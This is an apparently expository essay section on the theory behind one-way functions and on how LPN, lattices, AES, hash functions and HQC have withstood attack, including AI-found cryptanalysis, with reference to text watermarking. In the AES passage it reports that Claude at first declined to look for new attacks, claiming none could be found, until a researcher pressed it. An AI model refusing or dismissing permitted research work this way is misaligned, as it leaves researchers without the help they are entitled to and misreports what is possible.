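Signed metadata, reusable undetectable watermarks and unforgeable watermarks that anyone can check all need one-way functions. Cryptographers have proposed many candidates, and some have survived decades of attack, which is most of the evidence that such functions exist. Theorists who study the question without relying on any particular candidate haven't settled it. They have shown that the answer depends entirely on how hard one problem about compression is, and they can explain why several kinds of proof are bound to fail.

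### Levin's universal function

Levin's function is one-way if any function is. It treats the first log₂ n bits of its n-bit input as a program and the remaining bits as that program's input. It runs the program for at most n² steps and outputs the program together with the result.

Suppose a one-way function g exists. If g takes more than n² steps to compute, we can pad it by applying g to a small part of a longer input and copying the rest unchanged. The padded function is still one-way, and it runs within n² steps because n is now the length of the longer input. Once n is large enough for a program computing this function to fit into log₂ n bits, one in n inputs begins with that program. On most of those inputs, inverting Levin's function means inverting g, so every efficient attacker fails on roughly 1/n of all inputs.

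This makes the function only weakly one-way, since an attacker might still succeed 999,999 times in a million. Andrew Yao showed in the 1980s how to strengthen such functions by evaluating many independent copies. If an attacker fails on each copy with probability 1/n, the chance of inverting all n² copies separately is about e^(−n). Yao proved that attacking the copies jointly doesn't help much.

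Levin's function is useless in practice. If the shortest program for a one-way function were 1,000 bits long, the guarantee would apply only to inputs of at least 2^1000 bits. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) calls such functions "quite unnatural" and notes that their hardness has attracted little interest for its own sake. Levin's function therefore adds no evidence that one-way functions exist, but it shows that a proof that they exist could focus on one explicit function.

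### One-way functions and the shortest description

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a much more natural problem with the same property. It concerns how far a string can be compressed. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where the time limit t depends on the length of x.

For example, a string that repeats "01" 500 times has 1,000 bits, but a program of perhaps 200 bits can print it. Most strings can't be shortened like this. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than n, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,000 can be compressed that much. The time limit also matters. A short program can run every program under 1,000 bits and find the first 1,000-bit string, in numerical order, that none of them prints within the time limit. But this search takes far longer than the limit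 allows, so the string's Kᵗ is still at least 1,000.

*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states the theorem that, for any polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with fixed ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if computing Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard" means that there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gives the wrong answer with probability at least 1/p(n) on a random n-bit string, for all large enough n.

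One half of the proof builds a one-way function from this hardness. The function f takes a number w and a string of bits, runs the first w bits as a program for t steps, and returns w and the program's output. Someone who could invert f could compute Kᵗ(x) by looking for an input that produces (1, x), then (2, x), and so on, stopping at the first success.

The inversion algorithm is only guaranteed to work on typical outputs of f, but these cover all strings well enough. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, which contains the string and an instruction to print it. A random input to f therefore produces x and the correct value of Kᵗ(x) with probability at least

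2^(−(n+c)) / (n + c),

compared with the 2^(−n) chance of picking x directly. If inversion fails on a share δ of f's outputs, the algorithm for Kᵗ fails on at most 2ᶜ(n + c)δ of all strings. Since Kᵗ is mildly hard, δ can't be too small, so f is weakly one-way and Yao's method strengthens it.

The other half builds a pseudorandom generator from a one-way function. The generator's outputs have short descriptions (a program and a seed), while most random strings don't, so an algorithm that computed Kᵗ correctly for both would tell them apart. But an algorithm could be right about nearly all strings and still be wrong about every output of the generator. With 128-bit seeds and 1,000-bit outputs, the outputs make up at most one in 2^872 of all 1,000-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore designed a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and spreads its outputs almost evenly. This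 makes the outputs common enough that an algorithm with very few errors must get many of them right.

Encrypted files illustrate the theorem. If someone encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key, the cipher, the key and the number of zeros are a short description of the result. Compression software can't find this description and leaves the file at about its original size. If one-way functions didn't exist, an efficient program could measure the length of the shortest description of nearly every string, at least for infinitely many string lengths.

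Deciding whether Kᵗ(x) is below a given value is an NP problem, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that it is hard, even in the worst case. *One-way Functions and Partial MCSP* (Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2021) connected one-way functions to the average-case hardness of an NP-complete problem, that of finding the smallest circuit that agrees with a partly filled-in table of values.

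### Replacing average-case hardness with worst-case hardness

Theorists would prefer to assume only worst-case hardness, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Liu and Pass (2023), in *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, found the first problem whose worst-case hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. The problem again concerns Kᵗ, but only for strings whose shortest description would be barely shorter if programs had no time limit.

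This restriction makes worst-case and average-case hardness coincide. Suppose a computer generates strings by running random programs, and an algorithm fails on a set of strings with total probability one in a million. Someone with unlimited time could list the failures and identify each one by a codeword about 20 bits shorter than the string's shortest fast program, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Unlimited time therefore helps to compress every failure, and the restricted problem excludes such strings. If failures are rare enough, the algorithm is right about every string that remains.

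In a different characterisation, Shuichi Hirahara showed that one-way functions exist exactly when NP is hard in the worst case and a certain compression problem is NP-hard to approximate. The problem is to find the shortest fast program that prints a given string when it receives a random sample from a given source. Whether this problem is NP-hard to approximate is still open. If it is, the worst-case hardness of NP would be enough to show that one-way functions exist.

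More recently, Liu and Pass showed in *One-way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if it is hard in the worst case to distinguish incompressible strings from nearly incompressible ones. It is still not known whether the hardness of the general problem, distinguishing compressible from incompressible strings, would be enough.

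Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. If one-way functions exist, every NP problem has such a proof. Conversely, Hirahara and Nanashima (2024) proved that one-way functions exist if every NP problem has a zero-knowledge proof with negligible errors and NP is hard in the worst case, even for circuits designed separately for each input length. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) extends this to some proofs with much larger errors.

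Two results from 2026 show what it would take to rule out two of Impagliazzo's worlds. Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* concerns the world where NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. It studies the problem of finding the shortest program that fits noisy data about as well as any program can. The allowed approximation factor depends on ℓ, a measure of how complicated the source of the data is. NP is hard on average exactly when this problem is hard to approximate on average within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)), which is slightly less than ℓ. One-way functions fail to exist exactly when it is easy to approximate within a constant multiple of ℓ. Closing the small gap between the two factors would rule out Pessiland. The first version, from April, contained a flawed lemma, and the June revision recovered the main result with a simpler proof.

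The other result concerns a variant of Heuristica. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions such as whether White has a move after which, whatever Black replies, White can win on the next move. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, each can be solved in time 2^O(n/log n) in the worst case. This is faster than brute force, but far from polynomial. Ruling out Heuristica would require improving this bound to polynomial time.

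In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in October that such an improvement is equivalent to a statement about compression. The statement concerns two versions of a problem: distinguishing strings that a short program can produce in time t from strings that no short program can produce even within a higher time limit. In the easier version, the higher limit is a polynomial in t, such as t². In the harder version, it is only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string. The worlds would merge if a fast algorithm for the easier version always gave one for the harder version. The paper also proves that some common techniques cannot establish this implication.

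### Barriers to a proof

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so it faces the same obstacles. It has to rule out every efficient algorithm, however strange. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gave an example from his co-blogger William Gasarch of an algorithm that looks for a large group of mutually connected points in a network. It computes the eigenvalues of the network's matrix and checks whether two prime-numbered ones are far enough apart. Nobody expects this to work, but a proof of P ≠ NP must rule it out, along with infinitely many others.

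The oldest general way to rule out algorithms is diagonalization, which constructs a problem that disagrees with each possible algorithm on at least one input. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that this isn't enough to settle P versus NP. They imagined giving every program instant answers from an "oracle", and showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. Ordinary diagonalization only simulates programs, so its proofs hold with any oracle, a property theorists call relativizing. Such proofs therefore can't settle P versus NP. Goldberg and colleagues found the same limitation for their compression problem.

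The natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich published in the 1990s, is more closely connected to one-way functions. Many proofs that a function needs large circuits identify a property of the function's table of values. Most random functions have this property, no function with a small circuit has it, and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the table. For a function of 20 bits, the table has about a million entries.

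Such a test would break pseudorandom functions, because they have small circuits and their tables would therefore fail it, while random tables would usually pass. If some pseudorandom functions resist attacks that take somewhat more than polynomial time, on the order of 2^(k^ε) for a k-bit key and some ε > 0, then no natural proof can show that NP problems need large circuits. So if stronger forms of one-way function exist, there are fewer ways to prove that they do. A third barrier, algebrization, extends relativization to proofs that also use low-degree polynomials.

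There is also an obstacle to deriving hardness on average from P ≠ NP. For some problems, an algorithm that works on a small share of inputs can be made to work on all of them. Suppose a program can find x from gˣ modulo a prime for 1% of inputs. Given any gˣ, multiplying it by gʳ for a random r gives a uniformly random input whose answer is x + r. The program should solve one of these after about 100 attempts, and subtracting r from its answer gives x.

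No such method is known for an NP-complete problem, and Huang, Ilango and Ren (2023) describe results that make a black-box one unlikely. A method that used the average-case algorithm only as a black box and chose all its questions in advance, as in the example, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to one of its lower levels. Hirahara avoided this limit for the problem of estimating the size of the smallest circuit for a given table, by using the fact that the average-case algorithm is itself a short, fast program. A proof that this estimation problem is NP-hard would rule out Heuristica but not Pessiland.

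### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models independently proved ETH false.

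OpenAI's algorithm solves an instance with n variables and m conditions in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

as Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity. It can also count the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has the same basic consequence, that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input. In November Noam Mazor and Pass, the co-author of the theorem on Kᵗ, gave an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

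The improvement over 2ⁿ appears very slowly as n grows. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 97% of n for a million variables and 31% of n for 2^1024 variables. The real algorithm is even less practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the version with this running time searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

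Even for enormous inputs, the algorithm's running time is far from polynomial, so it doesn't show that any one-way function is insecure. Translating a cryptographic problem into 3-SAT also makes it larger. Suppose a function with a 128-bit key has a circuit of 10,000 gates. The usual translation uses about one variable per gate, so to beat a direct search of the 2¹²⁸ keys, a 3-SAT algorithm would need an exponent below 1.3% of the number of variables. Fortnow notes that the same increase in size prevents the algorithm from improving the best methods for several other NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n^o(1)), which is much faster than this one.

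Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom code can rely on the assumption that LPN with an n-bit secret is hard for attackers who run for 2^O(√n) steps. For a million-bit secret, √n is 1,000. An algorithm with OpenAI's exponent would need about 2^967,000 steps, even if translating LPN into 3-SAT added no variables. Each noisy equation involves about half of the secret bits, so splitting it into three-variable conditions adds about n/2 variables. An attacker needs more than n equations, so the 3-SAT instance has at least n²/2 variables, and trying every secret is faster than running the algorithm on it. A direct attack on LPN in time 2^O(n/log n) has been known since 2000, and it already made LPN easier than 3-SAT was assumed to be under ETH.

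The refutation does weaken one kind of evidence. In a document from about 2024, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gave two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP. The first was that many people had failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems. The second, which he found more compelling, was that a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The support for ETH was mainly of the first kind, and 27 years of failed attempts turned out to be a poor guide to whether it was true.

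One-way functions have some support of the second kind. If none exist, then efficient methods can break every cipher, hash function and signature scheme, at least for infinitely many key lengths, even though many of these schemes have unrelated designs. That would be far more surprising than a slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. But AI systems have searched intensively for attacks only since 2026, so people's past failures to find attacks are now weaker evidence than they used to be.

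### VP ≠ VNP and the permanent

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a result about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n-by-n matrix has an algebraic circuit, made of additions and multiplications, whose size is polynomial in n.

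Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, and that OpenAI proved a bound of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). The bounds hold over every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. If the hidden constant is 1, Anthropic's bound is about n^2.4 for n = 1 million and doesn't reach n^10 until n is about 10^434. The best known circuits use about 2ⁿ operations.

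The theorem does not produce a one-way function. It applies only to circuits that can do nothing but add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also examine individual bits and branch on their values. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an efficient program for the permanent.

If the permanent is hard for every efficient program in the worst case, it is also hard on average, by a method Richard Lipton published in 1991. Given any n × n matrix A of numbers modulo a prime larger than n + 1, the method picks a random matrix R and computes the permanent of A + tR for t = 1, 2, …, n + 1. Each of these matrices is uniformly random, so an algorithm that is right about nearly all matrices will usually compute all n + 1 permanents correctly. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so interpolation from these values gives its value at t = 0, which is the permanent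 of A.

Even this would not be enough, because nobody knows how to efficiently generate a random matrix together with its permanent. As in Pessiland, people could generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions.

The proofs are encouraging for a different reason. Aaronson writes that both first compress a circuit and then diagonalize, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. It is less clear how they avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier.

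### How confident experts are

Aaronson's stated confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The existence of one-way functions is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so someone with the same views could be no more confident in it than in P ≠ NP.

In June, Fortnow did not expect to live to see a proof settling P versus NP, by people or machines, because there was no viable approach. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to being settled. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), Fortnow had stopped predicting what AI would prove next, but still thought that P versus NP needed techniques that AI wouldn't come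 up with alone.

Proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the matching lower bound for matrix multiplication came later that month. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Many experts had expected matrix multiplication to take about n² operations, but the exponent is 9/4. Within two months, they had learned that 3-SAT was easier than they thought and matrix multiplication was harder.

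By early December 2026, nobody had published a proof that settles P versus NP or rules out any of Impagliazzo's five worlds. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt in which AI agents checked 457 small results in Lean in about 20 hours, with no sign that they were approaching an answer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies had unpublished results, but did not report a solution. The quantum algorithm for structured lattices discussed in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) affects particular candidate one-way functions but leaves open whether any one-way functions exist.

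## How well LPN, lattices and hash functions have withstood attack

Watermarking software has to use a particular function, such as the AES cipher or the SHA-256 hash. If someone breaks that function, the operator can switch to another candidate. Text published before the switch stays exposed, but new text is safe again. If one-way functions did not exist, every replacement would fail too.

An operator can also prepare for a break by combining two keyed functions, such as one built from AES and one built from SHA-256, each with its own key. The XOR of their outputs looks random as long as either function does. How much this protects the operator depends on how well each candidate has withstood attack and whether one discovery could break several at once.

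### LPN on a small scale

Most of the watermarks that survive editing depend on some form of learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding a secret string of bits from parity questions when some of the answers are wrong. A question about an n-bit secret s is a random n-bit string a, with 1s at the positions it covers. Its answer b gives the equation

b = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e) mod 2,

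where e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the secret is 101, and an attacker gets one answer for each of the seven possible sets of positions:

| Positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer given | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third answer is wrong. An attacker who trusts the first three answers gets the string 100, which agrees with only four of the seven answers. The true secret agrees with six, and no other string agrees with more than four. Trying all eight strings therefore finds the secret, but a 500-bit secret has 2⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many to try.

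Watermarks need the answers to look like coin tosses. Hiding the secret s is enough to ensure this, because an attacker who can tell the answers from coin tosses can also find s. To test whether the first bit of s is 1, the attacker tosses a coin for each equation and, on heads, flips both a₁ and b. If the first bit is 1, the two changes cancel and the equations are still valid. If it is 0, the answers become random. Repeating this test for every position gives the whole secret.

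### The best attacks on LPN

Linear algebra solves equations by adding them, which also adds their errors. If 10% of the equations have wrong answers, the sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of 64 is wrong 49.99997% of the time.

One way to attack LPN is to pick n equations, hope that none has an error, solve them, and check the result against other equations. With a 500-bit secret and 10% noise, the chance that all 500 equations are correct is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, so this takes about 2⁷⁶ attempts.

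Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a cleverer method, known as BKW, in 2000. For a 500-bit secret, the attacker can sort the equations by their first 72 positions and add pairs that match on all of them. The sums no longer involve the first 72 bits of the secret. After six such rounds, only 68 bits of the secret remain in the equations, and each equation is a sum of just 64 original ones. The answer to each of these equations is correct barely more often than a coin toss would be, but with enough equations the attacker can find the 68 bits that fit them best. The method needs to start with about 2⁷² equations, which would fill roughly 300 billion terabytes.

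The share of wrong answers affects the two methods very differently. For a 500-bit secret, the approximate costs are:

| Wrong answers | Attempts when guessing error-free equations | Equations for BKW |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2³³ | 2⁶³ |
| 10% | 2⁷⁶ | 2⁷² |
| 25% | 2²⁰⁸ | 2⁸⁴ |

If the share of wrong answers stays fixed as n grows, BKW takes time 2^O(n/log n), and no later method has improved more than the constant in the exponent. In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky showed how to use only slightly more than n equations, but this raises the time to 2^O(n/log log n). Known quantum algorithms don't help much. If the share of wrong answers shrinks as 1/√n, which is 4.5% for 500 bits, guessing takes only 2^O(√n) attempts, so schemes with this little noise need much longer secrets.

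### The variants that watermarks use

Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom code can rely on the assumption that LPN with a constant share of wrong answers can't be solved in 2^O(√n) steps. The BKW attack needs far more steps than that for large n, so the assumption has survived. But it doesn't establish that a code of any particular size is secure. A 16,384-bit codeword allows a secret of at most about 196 bits. If 10% of the answers are wrong, an attacker who knows the questions would need about a billion guesses to find the secret, and one ordinary computer could make them in a day or so. Unpredictable errors in the text would make the attack harder, but an operator who wanted a safe margin would need to use much longer codewords or rely on the code's alternative assumption, which allows longer secrets.

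Alrabiah and colleagues assume that LPN stays hard when the number of wrong answers is fixed in advance, which differs little from the usual assumption. If 10% of 10,000 answers are wrong on average, exactly 1,000 are wrong about 1.3% of the time, so a method that found the secret in the fixed version would also find it in at least 1.3% of ordinary cases.

Wang and Shang's proof uses sparse LPN, where each equation involves only a few positions of the secret. Its security depends heavily on the number of equations. With a 1,000-bit secret and three positions per equation, there are only about 166 million possible sets of positions. Among 180,000 random equations, about 98 pairs will use the same set. If 10% of answers are wrong, the two answers in a pair agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers, and 98 pairs are enough to tell the difference. In general, for an n-bit secret,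 equations with k positions become easy to distinguish from ones with random answers once there are about n^(k/2) of them. Nobody has published an efficient attack that works with far fewer.

In practice, the hidden parity checks have been weaker than LPN, as in the image watermark whose checks cover only three positions. The attacks that Anthropic published in July and November 2026 concern ciphers, hash functions and lattices, not LPN.

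### Ciphers and hash functions

The 128-bit version of AES scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The earlier attack had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in a huge table. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to compute a table entry that is the same for all 256 values.

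The improved attack still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ inputs that the attacker chooses. A service that writes a billion 1,000-token responses a day, and uses one function value per binary digit, would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ years to compute them. A user also can't choose most of those inputs. The best published attack on all ten rounds, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key.

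LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, fared worse. The best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs. Anthropic reported one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken. The same work improved attacks on the older hash function SHA-1 by less than tenfold and reported no improvement against SHA-256. By 2024 cryptographers had found two inputs with the same output for a version of SHA-256 with 31 of its 64 steps, but not for the full function.

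Finding two inputs with the same hash output would not necessarily break a watermark, because a watermark needs a pseudorandom function, not a collision-resistant one. Anyone can find such a pair in seconds for MD5, an obsolete hash function, but nobody has published a practical way to tell HMAC-MD5, the standard keyed version of MD5, from a random function.

No theorem derives the security of AES or SHA-256 from the hardness of another problem. The formal definition of a one-way function doesn't apply to AES-128, because its key has a fixed length. Confidence in AES comes from 25 years of failed attacks. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people tried and how well. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, had withstood two years of expert review when the AI model Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack cut the number of steps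 needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. AES has a much longer record than HAWK had, but most of that record predates AI systems that can do this kind of work.

The AES result also shows that an AI's failure to find a better attack may be poor evidence that none exists. Claude at first declined to look for new attacks, writing that nobody could improve on the existing ones. It succeeded only after a researcher pressed it to keep trying.

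### The lattice results of November 2026

Learning with errors is closely related to LPN. It uses whole numbers modulo some q instead of bits, and each answer is off by a small amount instead of sometimes being flipped. Finding the secret amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions. The security of two US standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, depends on problems of this kind.

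Both use structured lattices to keep their keys short. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs a 512 × 512 table of numbers, which it builds from four 256 × 256 blocks. The first row of each block determines the other rows, so 1,024 numbers describe all 262,144 entries. But this structure gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models. One of them exploits this pattern with a quantum algorithm. For blocks with n rows and a table k blocks wide, the running time is about

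n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, this is quasipolynomial, whereas earlier quantum attacks took exponential time.

The new algorithm is nevertheless slower at the sizes people use. Suppose, for illustration, that an old algorithm takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(16 log n). At n = 256, the old one takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. In this example, the new one is faster only when n exceeds about 5,000. The standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, which slows the new algorithm too.

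A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. By comparison, the designers of ML-KEM had estimated that the best earlier attack on its smallest version would take about 2¹⁵¹ operations on an ordinary computer. The panel expects others to improve the new attack, but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten real keys. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards, because a quantum computer would need far less effort to break the older systems they replace.

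The other three papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, where every number in the table is random. Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on these lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. Separate work has used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

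Unstructured lattices have theoretical support that AES lacks. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for random instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst case of certain lattice problems. LPN has comparable support only when almost half of the answers are wrong.

None of the text watermarks described earlier needs lattices. The result matters more for signed metadata, which may move to ML-DSA. A company that distrusts structured lattices could use the hash-based SLH-DSA instead, or attach signatures of both kinds, so a forger would have to break both.

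### HQC, a backup close to LPN

NIST, the US standards agency, has also chosen a backup for ML-KEM, called HQC, that doesn't use lattices (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). HQC's security depends on the difficulty of decoding an error-correcting code with no visible structure, which is nearly the same problem as LPN. In LPN, the secret corresponds to the message, the questions define the code, and the wrong answers are the errors in the received codeword.

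In the smallest version of HQC, the owner of a key picks two secret strings, x and y, each with 17,669 bits, of which only 66 are 1s. The public key consists of a random string h and

x + h·y,

where h·y is the sum of 66 rotated copies of h, one for each 1 in y. Each bit of h·y says whether the number of 1s in certain positions of y is odd or even. Adding x makes 66 of these answers wrong. The public key is therefore a set of LPN equations with three peculiarities: only about 0.4% of the answers are wrong, the secret has few 1s, and the questions are rotations of one another.

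An attacker can choose half of the 35,338 bits in x and y, assume they are all 0, and solve for the rest. The chance that the chosen half contains none of the 132 bits that are 1 is about 2⁻¹³². Eugene Prange proposed this kind of attack in 1962, and later refinements made it faster without changing how the exponent grows when errors are this rare.

A fast general method for solving LPN would probably break HQC too, but an attack on HQC might exploit the rotations and leave LPN unaffected. HQC thus gives encryption some protection against progress in attacking lattices, but it doesn't similarly protect an LPN-based watermark against better attacks on LPN. Cryptographers who look for attacks on HQC are also testing LPN, the problem behind pseudorandom codes, so the watermark benefits from their work.

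### The NSA's warning and the undisclosed attacks

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to cryptography that resists quantum computers, citing the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed (NSA 2026). In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

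Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's new standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. According to Basu and Sabin, Aaronson had written in November that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had unpublished cryptographic "bombshells". The companies' findings partly confirm this.

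Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are, or how the attacks work. Much of the public discussion relies on a list of algorithms that the NSA's guidance tells operators to look for, reproduced in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). The list includes EdDSA, pairing-based cryptography, and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Several provenance schemes use these. C2PA allows manifests to be signed with Ed25519, a form of EdDSA, and the publicly checkable watermark uses BLS signatures, which use pairings.

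The list has a more ordinary explanation than the secret attacks, though it could still be a clue to them. Matishak and Martin point out that none of these algorithms had approval for national security systems, and that the guidance doesn't call them broken. The guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin infers that some elliptic curves are weaker than people thought and that AI has probably made no progress on factoring. His reading is reasonable, but he presents it as a guess.

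The more specific claims are rumours. Schneier heard from an unnamed source that someone had broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, but cautioned that cryptographers call a system broken even when it is only weaker than expected. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so an attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break even though it would be far from practical. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that earlier claims on social media that someone had broken RSA were false.

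NIST (2026) assessed the results that Anthropic reported and remains confident in its new standards. Soghoian notes that NIST's statement appears to refer to the published lattice papers and doesn't address the private disclosures.

Even if the rumour about P-256 is true, it concerns a problem with a lot of algebraic structure, which AES, SHA-256 and LPN lack. A watermark that uses AES or SHA-256 as its pseudorandom function would be unaffected, and a company that signs manifests with P-256 could switch to another signature algorithm. To judge the remaining candidates, outsiders would also need to know about failed attacks. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems they tried to break, which resisted, and how much effort each attempt took.

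## What would fail if one-way functions were proved not to exist

Suppose someone proved that one-way functions do not exist, and attackers also had a fast program for inverting any function they can compute. Each scheme's guarantees would then fare as follows, where "never had" means that the scheme didn't offer the guarantee in the first place:

| Scheme | Undetectability | Soundness on innocent text | Robustness | Unforgeability |
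|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ–Gunn–Zamir | Lost | Kept | Never had, except to cropping | Never had |
| Pseudorandom codes | Lost | Kept | Kept against random edits, varies against chosen ones | Never had without added signatures |
| Publicly checkable watermarks | Lost | Kept | Kept, but slight | Lost |
| Green lists and SynthID-Text | Never had | Kept | Kept against casual edits | Never had |
| One-time keys | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
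| Signed metadata | Never had | Kept | Never had | Lost |
| Logs | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept against outsiders |

### Why the guarantees fare so differently

All the schemes would remain sound, but Christ and colleagues' proof of soundness would fail because it relies on the security of the pseudorandom function F. To restore the proof, an operator could add to each output of F a value of a random polynomial with as many coefficients as the text has binary digits. The numbers the detector computes from any one seed would then be truly independent, and the original calculation would apply. For texts of up to 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 binary digits, the polynomial would add 272 kilobytes to the key.

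Innocent text is also safe from false detection under the publicly checkable scheme. BLS allows only one valid signature for each opening block. The software encodes that signature in 360 bits and the checker corrects up to two errors, so it accepts about 65,000 of the 2³⁶⁰ possible strings. If the bits hidden in an unrelated text behave like coin tosses, the chance of a match at any one starting point is about 2^(−344). That chance stays the same for other people's text even if attackers can compute signatures.

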